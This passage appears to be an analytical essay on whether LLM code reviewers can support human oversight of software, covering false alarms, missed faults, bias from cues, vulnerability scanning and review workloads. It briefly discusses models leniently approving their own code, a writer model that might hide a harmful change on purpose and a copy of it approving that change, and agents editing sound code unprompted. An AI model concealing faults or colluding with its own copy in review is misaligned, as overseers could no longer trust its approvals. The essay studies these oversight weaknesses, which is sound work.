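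*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models, most of them small and fast, and also found that many of the programs labeled correct were not. The test code for one collection defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. One task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program labeled correct returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Under the original scoring, a model that rejected this program would have been marked wrong.

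The table shows the share of "correct" programs that the models rejected at each stage of the check:

| Models and scoring | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, after stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, after checking disputed programs by hand | 3.7% | 5.9% |

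The rows also differ in that the last two include Java programs and the two studies used different settings. Still, newer models evidently raise far fewer false alarms, and many of the remaining alarms pointed to real faults that the tests had missed. The figure in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

If 10 of every 100 programs are faulty, these rates give about 5.3 false alarms and 9.9 correct flags when the model has to explain and fix, so about a third of the flags are wrong. In return, the developer gets a proposed repair that passes the tests for about nine of the ten faulty programs. But 29% of the fixes that models proposed for programs with no known defect failed the tests or didn't run.

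Being able to run code doesn't necessarily make a reviewer less strict. Farrag gave 300 of the programs to OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra. The agent approved none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18%), some of which may have had real defects. In 168 reviews it wrote its own fix and ran only that. Running only the fix can show that it works, but not that the original program was wrong.

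*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found a similar pattern in hardware design. Twelve models judged 114 pairs of circuit descriptions, one correct and one faulty, without simulating them. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the faulty circuits, but models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% and GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9%, so a company can't assume that one model's false alarm rate applies to another.

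Some of these false alarms occurred because the standard format required a model to give its verdict before its reason. In 15 cases, a model gave one verdict and then argued for the opposite. When Mahmud asked for step-by-step reasoning first, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length before answering.

### Misses become more common with natural faults

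The six models Farrag tested approved only 0.8% of the faulty programs when they had to explain and fix. At that rate, they would approve fewer than one of the company's 50 faulty changes. But Farrag's test used known faults in short functions, each with a written requirement, and faults that nobody planted seem harder to spot.

The supposedly correct programs test this, because 79 of them had defects that both the collections' builders and the stronger tests had missed. Farrag's counts imply that the six models rejected these programs in about 285 of 474 reviews and approved them in the other 40%. Some of the defects are excusable because 29 of the programs fail only at extreme numbers. Without those programs, the models still missed the defects in roughly three in ten reviews. The true rate is probably higher, because a defect that every model missed was unlikely to be found.

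Mahmud compared real and artificial faults on 42 circuit designs. The real faults were mistakes a model had made while writing the circuit, and the artificial ones came from changing a single operation in a correct design. The twelve models missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). One explanation is that a swapped operator is easier to notice than a model's own mistake, because the code containing that mistake looks right throughout.

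Results on real pull requests are worse still. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (June 2026) compared five models and reports an F1 of 0.847 on artificial pull requests and 0.066 on real ones, where 1 is perfect. The models found almost none of the performance problems, such as code that queries a database once for every item in a list. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models and review tools on real multi-round reviews. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, while Qwen3-Max, Kimi-K2 and two tools built for reviewing pull requests missed most of the known defects.

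Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real pull request, so researchers compare a model's comments with a partial one, and a sound comment that isn't on the list can count as a false alarm. A score of 0.066 therefore doesn't mean that the models missed 93% of the faults. Also, none of the models named here is among the strongest of late 2026. Even so, the large gap in results between artificial and real pull requests is a good reason not to apply a miss rate from planted faults to a company's own code.

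Asking a model several times doesn't help much. When Mahmud drew five answers from each of three models, all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the circuits, and a majority vote was no more accurate than a single answer. A model that misses a fault once will usually miss it again. If misses were random, a reviewer that missed 20% of faults would miss the same one in all five reviews only 0.03% of the time (0.2^5). Even a vote among three different models was only as accurate as the best single model.

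### Irrelevant cues

A reviewer should reach the same verdict whatever anyone says about the code's style or origin. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 5,352 pairs of answers to programming problems. Each pair had one right answer and one wrong one, and the judge had to pick the better of the two. In some trials the instructions included a short note favouring the first answer, and the researchers repeated each trial with the order reversed. They tried eleven such notes and treated the order itself as a twelfth cue.

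These are the results for one of the judges, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, when it compared two programs:

| What the note said about the first program | Accuracy, correct program first | Accuracy, correct program second |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Its author has a confident tone, the other a hesitant one | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| It is a refined revision, the other a draft | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| It is long and detailed, the other concise | 30.4% | 72.1% |

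With the note about tone, the judge picked the first program 92% of the time, whether or not that program was correct. The second column alone would therefore make it look like an excellent judge. The note about length made the judge avoid the first program instead.

This judge has only 3 billion parameters and was barely better than chance to begin with. The second judge, Qwen3-4B, was more accurate without a note, and notes changed its accuracy much less. Zhao and colleagues also report large effects for an OpenAI GPT model, but those figures are hard to accept. The GPT model's overall accuracy changes by exactly as much as Qwen3-4B's, to a hundredth of a percentage point, in all 33 combinations of note and task, which would not happen if the two models had been tested separately.

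The study is therefore good evidence only about small models. Stronger models seem to be less affected, at least by the order in which they see the options. When Mahmud showed models both circuits of a pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct one in both orders for 98% of the pairs. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer when the order changed for 20 of 114 pairs.

Pull requests are full of such cues because authors describe their changes as tidy, tested and final. In the Selenium task described earlier, a comment and the description both stated what the code was meant to do, and every model approved the faulty condition. A model may also be lenient towards a patch it has just written. A company can reduce these influences by having the model judge the code before it sees the description, and then checking the description against the code.

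### Vulnerabilities in other people's code

The strongest evidence against the fifth premise comes from security. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of vulnerabilities models find on CyberGym, an academic test, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Ticong's *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (2026) reports on findings in 25 projects. Some of those findings led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers securely.

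By November 2, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, according to Anthropic. The models had not written the code, and many of the projects are large, so the thousands of confirmed reports are evidence that models can read such code.

But the 94.2% covers only about a sixth of the candidates. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also notes that the findings classed as valid include duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The firms have not reviewed the other 31,590 candidates, and if they began with the most convincing ones, the overall rate is lower. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers and acknowledges that these may include false positives.

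VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) takes a much dimmer view of the project. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and its researcher Patrick Garrity counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
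|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The small number of fixes is weak evidence of how accurate the reports are. A real flaw stays unfixed until a maintainer has time for it, and many maintainers are volunteers who receive thousands of reports at once. The ledger also lags behind Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 fixed flaws, as Cornelißen notes. Duplicates don't count against accuracy either, because a flaw that someone else also reported is probably real. Withdrawn entries are a better sign of error, and they make up 5.7% of the ledger.

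The reports' accuracy also depends on what they claim. Anthropic's scanner was right much more often that code had a problem than that the problem was a security vulnerability. It sent curl 45 reports, and Stenberg writes that 41 identified problems, most of them trivial. But according to VulnCheck, of the first 34 reports that curl published, the project decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low-severity vulnerabilities, while nine were still awaiting a decision.

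None of these counts includes the flaws that the models missed. CyberGym does measure misses, and a model that scores just over 85% on it still misses almost 15% of the vulnerabilities.

This evidence refutes the fifth premise if the premise means that models are wrong about most code, and a company would be foolish to ignore a leading model's report of a fault. But a model's approval still can't rule out a disastrous fault, which may be all the premise means. No study has measured what share of natural faults a leading model misses across a large codebase, and the smaller tests suggest that it is well above zero.

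### What tests, static analysis and proofs can settle

A company can reduce how much it has to take on trust by adding checks that don't depend on a model's judgement.

Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are conclusive about those inputs if the expected results are right. Jin and Chen used tests to catch their models' false alarms. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they tested both versions, and they overruled the model if the two behaved identically or if only the fix failed. On one collection, this cut the share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, averaged over the five models, but it also slightly increased the number of faulty programs approved.

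The method depends on the quality of the tests. When Farrag applied it to the newer models' verdicts on Python programs, it wrongly overruled 11 correct rejections when using working tests, and 19 when using the original test code, which never ran its checks. Comparing a program with a proposed fix can also expose faults that no test covers. In 64 cases, the two gave different results on an input that the requirement allowed, and in 57 of them the requirement supported the fix over the supposedly correct program. A model's fix can therefore suggest which inputs to try, even to someone who doesn't trust the model's verdict.

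A static analyser is a program that checks code against fixed rules without running it. One rule might forbid a function from using a value before setting it. The analyser applies its rules to every line in the same way, however confidently the code is described, but it can find only the problems its rules cover. A typical analyser wouldn't flag `late_fee`, because no general rule specifies the day on which a company's late fees begin.

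*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) shows how such rules can restrain a model. Agents were told to review and fix five sound pull requests. Without a rule checker's report, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. When given reports from a checker that had found nothing to fix, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. But the study also exposed gaps in two of the checker's rules, and an agent that defers to a checker will miss the same problems the checker does. Someone also has to act on the warnings. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which static analysis detected problems that agents had introduced, and 22.7% of those problems were still in the latest version of the projects.

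A machine-checked proof comes closest to certifying that code has no faults. Someone states precisely what the code should do, and a person or a model writes a proof that the code does this for every input. A small program then checks each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

For `late_fee`, let d be the number of days late, and take a balance of at least 500 cents. The loop runs for days 1 to d − 1, so it counts max(0, d − 4) days after the third. Before the cap, the function charges 25 × max(0, d − 4) cents, while the company's rule requires 25 × max(0, d − 3). When d is 4, the function charges nothing and the rule requires 25 cents. The cap is a tenth of the balance, which is at least 50 cents, so it doesn't change either amount. Any attempt to prove that the function follows the rule must therefore fail for every such balance. After someone corrects the fifth line, the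 proof succeeds and covers every possible delay, which no set of tests could do.

The proof covers only the statement that someone wrote down. If a programmer or a model derived that statement from the faulty code, the statement would require 25 × max(0, d − 4), and the checker would accept a proof that the faulty function is correct. So a person who knows the company's policy still has to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the code. The proof also assumes that the programming language, the libraries and the machine behave as described.

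A proof about one function also doesn't cover the rest of the codebase. If a colleague extends the grace period to a week and updates the statement being proved to match, the checker will accept a new proof even though the e-mails about fees are now wrong. To catch this, someone who knew about the e-mails would have to add to the statement a requirement that the e-mails match the fees.

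## What AI reading can and cannot do for human oversight

The sceptic's sixth premise was that people who depend on a model's verdict do not oversee the software. To oversee it, in the sceptic's sense, they must be able to notice a harmful or faulty change and stop it. They could read the code themselves instead, but models now write more code than people have time to read. Experiments also suggest that people understand code less well when a model has written it for them.

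### What oversight requires of a person

Suppose a manager has to approve the pull request that extends the grace period in `late_fee` from three days to a week. The manager needs to know what the change is for. If the company promised the longer period only to business customers, the change is wrong even though the code works as written, and nothing in the code would show this.

The manager also needs a way to detect a serious fault, such as the e-mail that tells customers on the fourth day that fees have begun. Reading the code is one way, but tests, a colleague or an AI reviewer may work as well or better.

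Finally, the manager needs the power to hold up the release, because finding the e-mail problem does not by itself stop the faulty code from shipping.

An AI reader mainly helps detect faults. It can also describe what a change does, which makes it easier to compare the change with its purpose, but someone has to know what the company wants. The power to refuse a change depends on the company's rules.

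Managers who can't program have always relied on programmers' verdicts about code, and presumably some of them still oversaw their software. Relying on someone else's verdict therefore doesn't by itself rule out oversight. It does so only if the verdict is too weak, or too closely tied to whoever wrote the code, for the manager to catch what matters.

### More code than people can read

Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, as Infobae reported that October from a securities filing. Anthropic sells the model, so it is hardly a typical company. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, adds that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (To merge a change is to accept it into the codebase.)

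If programmers produce eight times as much code, people can't read it eight times as fast. Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, cites two limits from research on code review. Reviewers find little more after about an hour, and they catch few defects when they read more than 400 lines an hour. Depierre guesses that most people can manage about two such hours a day. If a programmer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024, a colleague needed 15 minutes to review them. Reviewing eight times as much would take two hours, the colleague's whole capacity for the day.

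At 400 lines an hour, a person would need 125,000 hours to read Stripe's 50 million lines of code. That would take 250 years at two hours a day, 250 working days a year. One pass by a model costs about $4,000.

The best evidence on how companies cope comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of programming teams. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare what changed in firms that had adopted them with what changed over the same months in firms that had not. This isolates the effect of the agents only if both groups would otherwise have developed alike. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the figures from the November version of the paper, which covers 720,542 engineers and finds larger effects than the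 August version:

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

Much of the extra code was waiting for review. In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, reviews took 58.5% longer, and reviewers wrote 38.6% more comments per change. Firms responded by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and on review rose by 43.4%.

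Hiring doesn't easily increase a firm's capacity to review code. Although 79.1% of the firms had AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing, and in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code. Review capacity therefore depends on how many people understand each part of the software, and new employees take time to learn it.

Days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams approve the flood of changes without really reading them, but withdrew the claim after seeing these figures. Bug reports per developer did not rise significantly, so Woodruff now thinks the queue forms because reviewers are catching bad changes and sending them back. That is plausible, but as Woodruff points out, the paper has no data on serious failures, and firms that pay to track their programmers' work may be more disciplined than most.

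*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites much worse figures from Faros AI, which sells software to programming teams. As teams used more AI, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. If the second figure is a count, the share merged without review may not have risen, because the total number of pull requests grew by a similar amount in Chen and Stratton's data. Faros followed teams as their use of AI increased, but other things may also have changed for those teams during that time. Chen and Stratton account for this by comparing with other firms, so their results deserve more weight. However, average approval times exclude changes merged without review, so more code may be going unread even though reviews slowed at most firms.

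### How well people understand code a model wrote for them

Programmers usually learn how a program works by writing it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested what happens when a model writes the program instead. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. The three Java tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices. Each task needed only one method (a function in Java).

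Each participant solved one task alone, solved another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted faults, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition, in both of the participant's solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants did not know in advance that they would be tested this way.

| Code | Planted faults found | Average time | Share of marked lines that were wrong |
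|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

People finished 20% faster on code they had written alone than on code they had produced with the model, and found 11% more of the faults (8.5 percentage points). Working with the model had cut the time to write a solution from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, so they saved about ten minutes and later lost only 30 seconds. The missed faults matter more, since one of them could take far more than ten minutes to fix.

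Some of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they had found 59.3% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original line, compared with 34.3% in the model's code. They searched for the faults in the same session, so the gap might shrink once they had forgotten both programs.

The model was Qwen3-32B, an older open model, with written reasoning switched off. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grading task, it failed on the first attempt ten times out of ten. Participants often had to work out what was wrong, which must have taught them something about the code. A current agent would solve such tasks at once and give its user less reason to read the code. Oertel and colleagues also mention the opposite possibility, that a better model would write code that is closer to what people expect and so easier to follow.

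The last row of the table matters most for oversight because reviewers normally read code that someone else produced. People reading a single method missed a third of the planted faults, even though they had its description and knew it contained faults. The comparison is slightly uneven because that code had five planted faults and the others had four. Still, anyone who rejects AI reviewers because they miss faults has to consider how many faults people miss.

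In a trial described by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin studied learning by having 52 mostly junior developers build two features with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50%, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Developers with the assistant finished the features about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

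Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people who understand more may also ask better questions.

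In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that edits files directly, which is closer to current practice. They asked 54 students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses, using GPT-4.1. Half had the agent, and the other half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code, so they had to write most of the program themselves. The students with the agent produced more accurate programs in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code.

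Reviewing the agent's edits helped less than one might hope. Students who approved changes file by file answered about 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. But each group had only six or seven people, and the students who approved changes file by file already knew more about web programming. They also scored below the average of the students who had written their own code.

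The students answered most of the questions without seeing their code, so the scores partly measure memory, whereas a reviewer can always look at the code. When both groups had to extend their programs without the agent, the students who had used it earlier understood less but started from better code, and they did about as well as the others.

A programmer who wants to understand an agent's code can direct the agent closely as it writes. In *Read Less, Steer More*, ezyang advises treating the agent as a very fast typist and making it justify or redo anything that seems wrong. The experiments fit this advice. In the study by Oertel and colleagues, people who copied the task description into their prompts and kept the model's code unchanged took longer to find faults later. But directing the agent takes up some of the time the agent saves, and it can't help a reviewer who first sees the code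 after it is finished.

### What reviewers say about their own reviews

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe about reviewing AI-written code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools and gains if companies worry about review, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

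The 47% may include many organisations where people read the code as well. In the same survey, 82% said that developers review most or all AI-generated code by hand before it is merged. However, 58% said that when reviewing they understand a change's intent but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. Without that context, a reviewer of the grace-period pull request would not know about the e-mails.

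These are opinions from people who chose to answer, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. They fit the experiments, where people could check small pieces of code reasonably well but still missed many of the errors.

### Reading every line

One response is to require that a person read every line of code before it is merged. A careful reader can notice faults that nobody thought to test for. Reading also maintains the supply of people who know the code, and the firms in Chen and Stratton's data depend on such people for most of their reviews. Reviews also do more than find bugs. Osmani cites a 2013 study at Microsoft in which only 14% of 570 review comments were about defects. In the rest, reviewers shared knowledge, suggested better approaches or upheld the team's conventions.

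A company that requires human approval can't easily ensure that reviewers read the code carefully. At 400 lines an hour, a 1,000-line pull request takes two and a half hours to review, which is more careful reading than a person can do in a day, by Depierre's estimate. Someone with five such requests waiting will skim them, and the record will look the same as if they had read every line. In Russo's data on public projects, more than half of agents' accepted pull requests were merged within six minutes, which is enough time to read about 40 lines carefully.

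*The End of Code Review* (2026) makes the most extreme form of this objection. It argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review, including spreading knowledge within the team, more cheaply than people can. Compulsory human review would then delay delivery and provide only the appearance of assurance. The concern about appearances is sound, because an approval given without careful reading is worse than none if others rely on it. But that is an argument against pretending to read the code, not against human review. If no person looks at changes to the grace period, nobody can point out that the company never promised a week to everyone.

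The rule still makes sense for small amounts of critical code. If 2,000 lines of a company's code control who may move money, two people can each read all of them in five hours, spread over a few days.

### Reading selectively

Two years earlier, Osmani recommended reading every generated line, but has since changed position. Osmani now holds that every change needs some review and a person who is responsible for the decision to ship it, but that a careful human reading of each line is only one way to provide that review. An AI reader can cover the routine changes while people concentrate on the sensitive ones. Osmani discloses helping to build a tool that writes code.

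According to Osmani, how much code a team can leave unread depends on how hard it is to check that code and to undo a failure the checks miss. Anyone can see a wrong colour on a web page, and a programmer can reverse it in minutes. A fault that sends payments to the wrong account may be hard to notice and impossible to reverse. In the earlier essay, Osmani also considers how long the code will be in use and how many people will need to understand it.

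At Anthropic, an AI reviewer examines nearly every pull request, but a person still approves what merges and decides how closely to read it. Since Anthropic introduced the reviewer, the share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, but that figure doesn't measure how many problems it misses.

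Anthropic also looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them. The review would have been well worth having, but most of the incidents would still have happened. The bugs had already got past whatever checks were in place, so the figure isn't the reviewer's catch rate for bugs in general.

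The main objection is that someone has to choose what to read before knowing where the faults are. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer attention. The size of a change is a poor guide. For example, the grace-period pull request changes a single character, so it would look routine to anyone sorting changes by length.

It works better to sort changes by what the code does. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payment logic, access rights, database structure or interfaces shared between programs should go to an engineer who owns that area. This rule would send the grace-period change to someone in billing, who might well remember the e-mails. It wouldn't help with the reordered invoices, because the engineer who owns invoicing may not know about the nightly program that depends on their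 order.

A company can estimate how often its sorting fails by having people read a random sample of the supposedly routine changes. If 2% of these changes contain a serious fault and people read 100, they should find about two, or fewer if they overlook some. This won't catch faults in the changes nobody reads, but a high count would show that the company is sorting badly.

### Whether review can make up for an unreliable author

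Depierre rejects the idea that companies can use unreliable coding assistants safely as long as a person reviews the output. The argument runs as follows:

1. Coding assistants often get things wrong, and even their supporters compare them to interns.
2. Code from such an author needs a thorough review, well beyond the light one that most teams practise.
3. A thorough review covers at most 400 lines an hour, for only a few hours a day.
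4. So a programmer who reviews properly can add a few thousand lines a day at best, and realistically fewer than 1,000, including tests and configuration.
5. A programmer who adds more than that is not reviewing properly.

Depierre also mentions tentative evidence that people who review AI-generated code find fewer defects than usual but feel more confident that they have found them all. If this is right, the limits in step 3 are optimistic, because they come from research on people reading human-written code.

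The part of the argument about readers is the strongest. Steps 3 to 5 hold no matter how good the author is, and given those steps, we would expect the queues in Chen and Stratton's data.

Step 1 is outdated. Depierre published the essay in July 2026 but wrote it nearly a year earlier, and models have improved a great deal since then. The best now succeed about 95% of the time on Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with those from people in popular public projects. The agents' code contained warning signs of security problems no more often than people's code, and it needed no more follow-up work per line.

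But the agents differed widely. Compared with people's changes, the odds that a project would later undo a change were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. The good results may also be partly due to people, who reviewed the code before it was merged and may have given the agents well-defined tasks. GitHub Copilot's pull requests received several human reviews each. So the study is better evidence that agents and reviewers together produce sound code than that agents would do so alone. By contrast, CodeRabbit examined 470 public pull requests in December 2025 and reported 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI. Osmani cites this figure but warns that the company has an interest in the result.

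Depierre's conclusion also assumes that a person does all the checking. Several imperfect checks can make up for an imperfect author if they fail on different changes. If 5% of an author's changes are faulty and each of three checks independently catches 80% of the faults, then 5% × 0.2³, or 0.04%, of changes reach customers with a fault. An AI reader doesn't tire after an hour, so it can be one of these checks for every change. But this calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, and a language model reading the code may well make the same mistakes as the one that wrote it.

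### A blind spot that writer and reader share

Suppose a law requires the company to send a written warning within 30 days of a missed payment. A programmer asks a model to write the check, and the model leaves two days to spare:

```python
def warning_due(days_late):
    return days_late >= 28
```

It also writes two tests, one confirming that no warning is due at 27 days and the other that a warning is due at 28. Both pass. The same model then reviews the change in a new session, which removes most of the leniency models show towards work they have just produced. It compares the code with the law, finds that 28 is less than 30, and approves the change.

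In this codebase, `days_late` comes from `working_days`, which skips weekends and public holidays. Twenty-eight working days take at least 38 calendar days, so every warning goes out at least eight days too late. When the model wrote the function, the tests and the review, it treated `days_late` as calendar days, which would be correct in most billing code. The company therefore seems to have three confirmations that the code is right, but all three depend on the same mistake.

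Someone in the billing department or a reader that traced `days_late` back to its source might have noticed the problem. A test with real dates might also have revealed it, for instance one that set a due date of March 2 and checked that the warning had gone out by April 1.

A few such faults can outweigh all the others. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and that a copy of the writer catches 90% of ordinary faults but none that come from a blind spot it shares with the writer. A different reader also catches 90% of ordinary faults, and 80% of those in the writer's blind spot. The readers' misses are otherwise independent. The table gives the average number of serious faults that every reader would miss:

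| Readers | If all 20 faults are ordinary | If 5 of the 20 are in the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the writer | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Two copies of the writer | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| One copy and one different reader | 0.2 | 1.2 |

With the blind spot, a second copy of the writer removes only about one more fault, while a different reader removes more than five. A company that tested the copy on ordinary planted faults would measure a miss rate of 10%, but the true rate is about a third (6.5 out of 20).

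A model reviewing code sometimes makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. In the security test described earlier, models approved about a fifth of the insecure programs they had written themselves. Using a different company's model may help, but models learn from much of the same public code, and combining three different models did not improve results in Mahmud's hardware tests.

A company can measure how much two readers' misses overlap by giving both the same code with known faults. If each reader misses 20% of the faults and their misses are independent, about 4% will get past both. If 15% get past both, the second reader adds little. A copy of the model that wrote the code is an especially poor choice of reader when the writer might hide a harmful change on purpose, since whatever led the writer to hide it could also lead the copy to approve it.

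### When an AI reader adds assurance

An AI reader helps oversight most when its errors differ from the code writer's, people can check its claims, and the company measures how many faults it misses. Reported faults are easier to handle because people can check them. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. These checks protect developers from false alarms but don't reveal faults the tool missed.

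A model's approval of code is easier to check if the model has to list the assumptions it relied on. For `warning_due`, the list should include "`days_late` counts calendar days", which someone who knows the billing system could reject in seconds without reading any code. People could then focus on judging claims about the business, where they often have knowledge the model lacks, instead of following the code line by line. This would work only for assumptions the model identified, and people would soon stop reading a long list of obvious ones.

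In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said that their organisations track defects that reach customers, and 24% said that theirs track no measures of code review at all. A company that tracks these defects can test an AI reader as Anthropic did, by giving it the changes that caused past failures. This test uses naturally occurring faults, but it leaves out those that nobody has discovered.

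An AI reader with a perfect test score may still miss faults. One that misses 3% of faults has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of catching all of 100 past faults. To show with 95% confidence that a reader misses no more than 1%, a company would need to test it on about 300 faults and find no misses.

The sixth premise therefore holds for a manager whose only check is the approval of a copy of the model that wrote the code, because that manager can stop only the faults the model recognises. The premise does not hold for a manager who knows what each change is for, uses a reader that has a known miss rate and tends to miss different faults than the writer does, and sends the most dangerous changes to someone who understands that part of the system. That manager also depends on a model's verdict, but can still notice and stop most serious faults, perhaps more than by reading the code without a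 model.

### Keeping the power to refuse

In either case, people can stop a fault only if they are free to say no, and reviewers are under growing pressure to approve. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. These projections may be far off, but executives will see the same contrast in their own companies.

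Woodruff observes that a company can make review faster by submitting smaller changes, writing better tests and giving reviewers better tools, or by approving more changes automatically and setting targets for speed. The average time to approval falls in both cases, so managers who watch only that number can't tell which approach the company took.

Responsibility can also end up with the wrong person. In the LeadDev survey, 48% of respondents said the person who requested a change is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Only 14% named the person who approved it. But the person who requested a change usually wants it to go ahead, and an approver who won't be held accountable for the result has little to gain by delaying it.

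One safeguard is to let an AI reader block changes but never approve them. Anthropic's reviewer cannot approve anything, and its findings only add to what the human approver knows. If people keep reading as carefully as before, adding such a reader can't let more faults through.

People may read less carefully once they have an AI reader, though. Suppose a reviewer alone catches 67% of faults, about the rate for unfamiliar code in the study by Oertel and colleagues, and an AI reader independently catches 60%. Together they miss 0.33 × 0.40, or 13%. If the reviewer comes to trust the AI reader and stops looking, the AI reader alone misses 40%, more than the 33% the reviewer missed alone.
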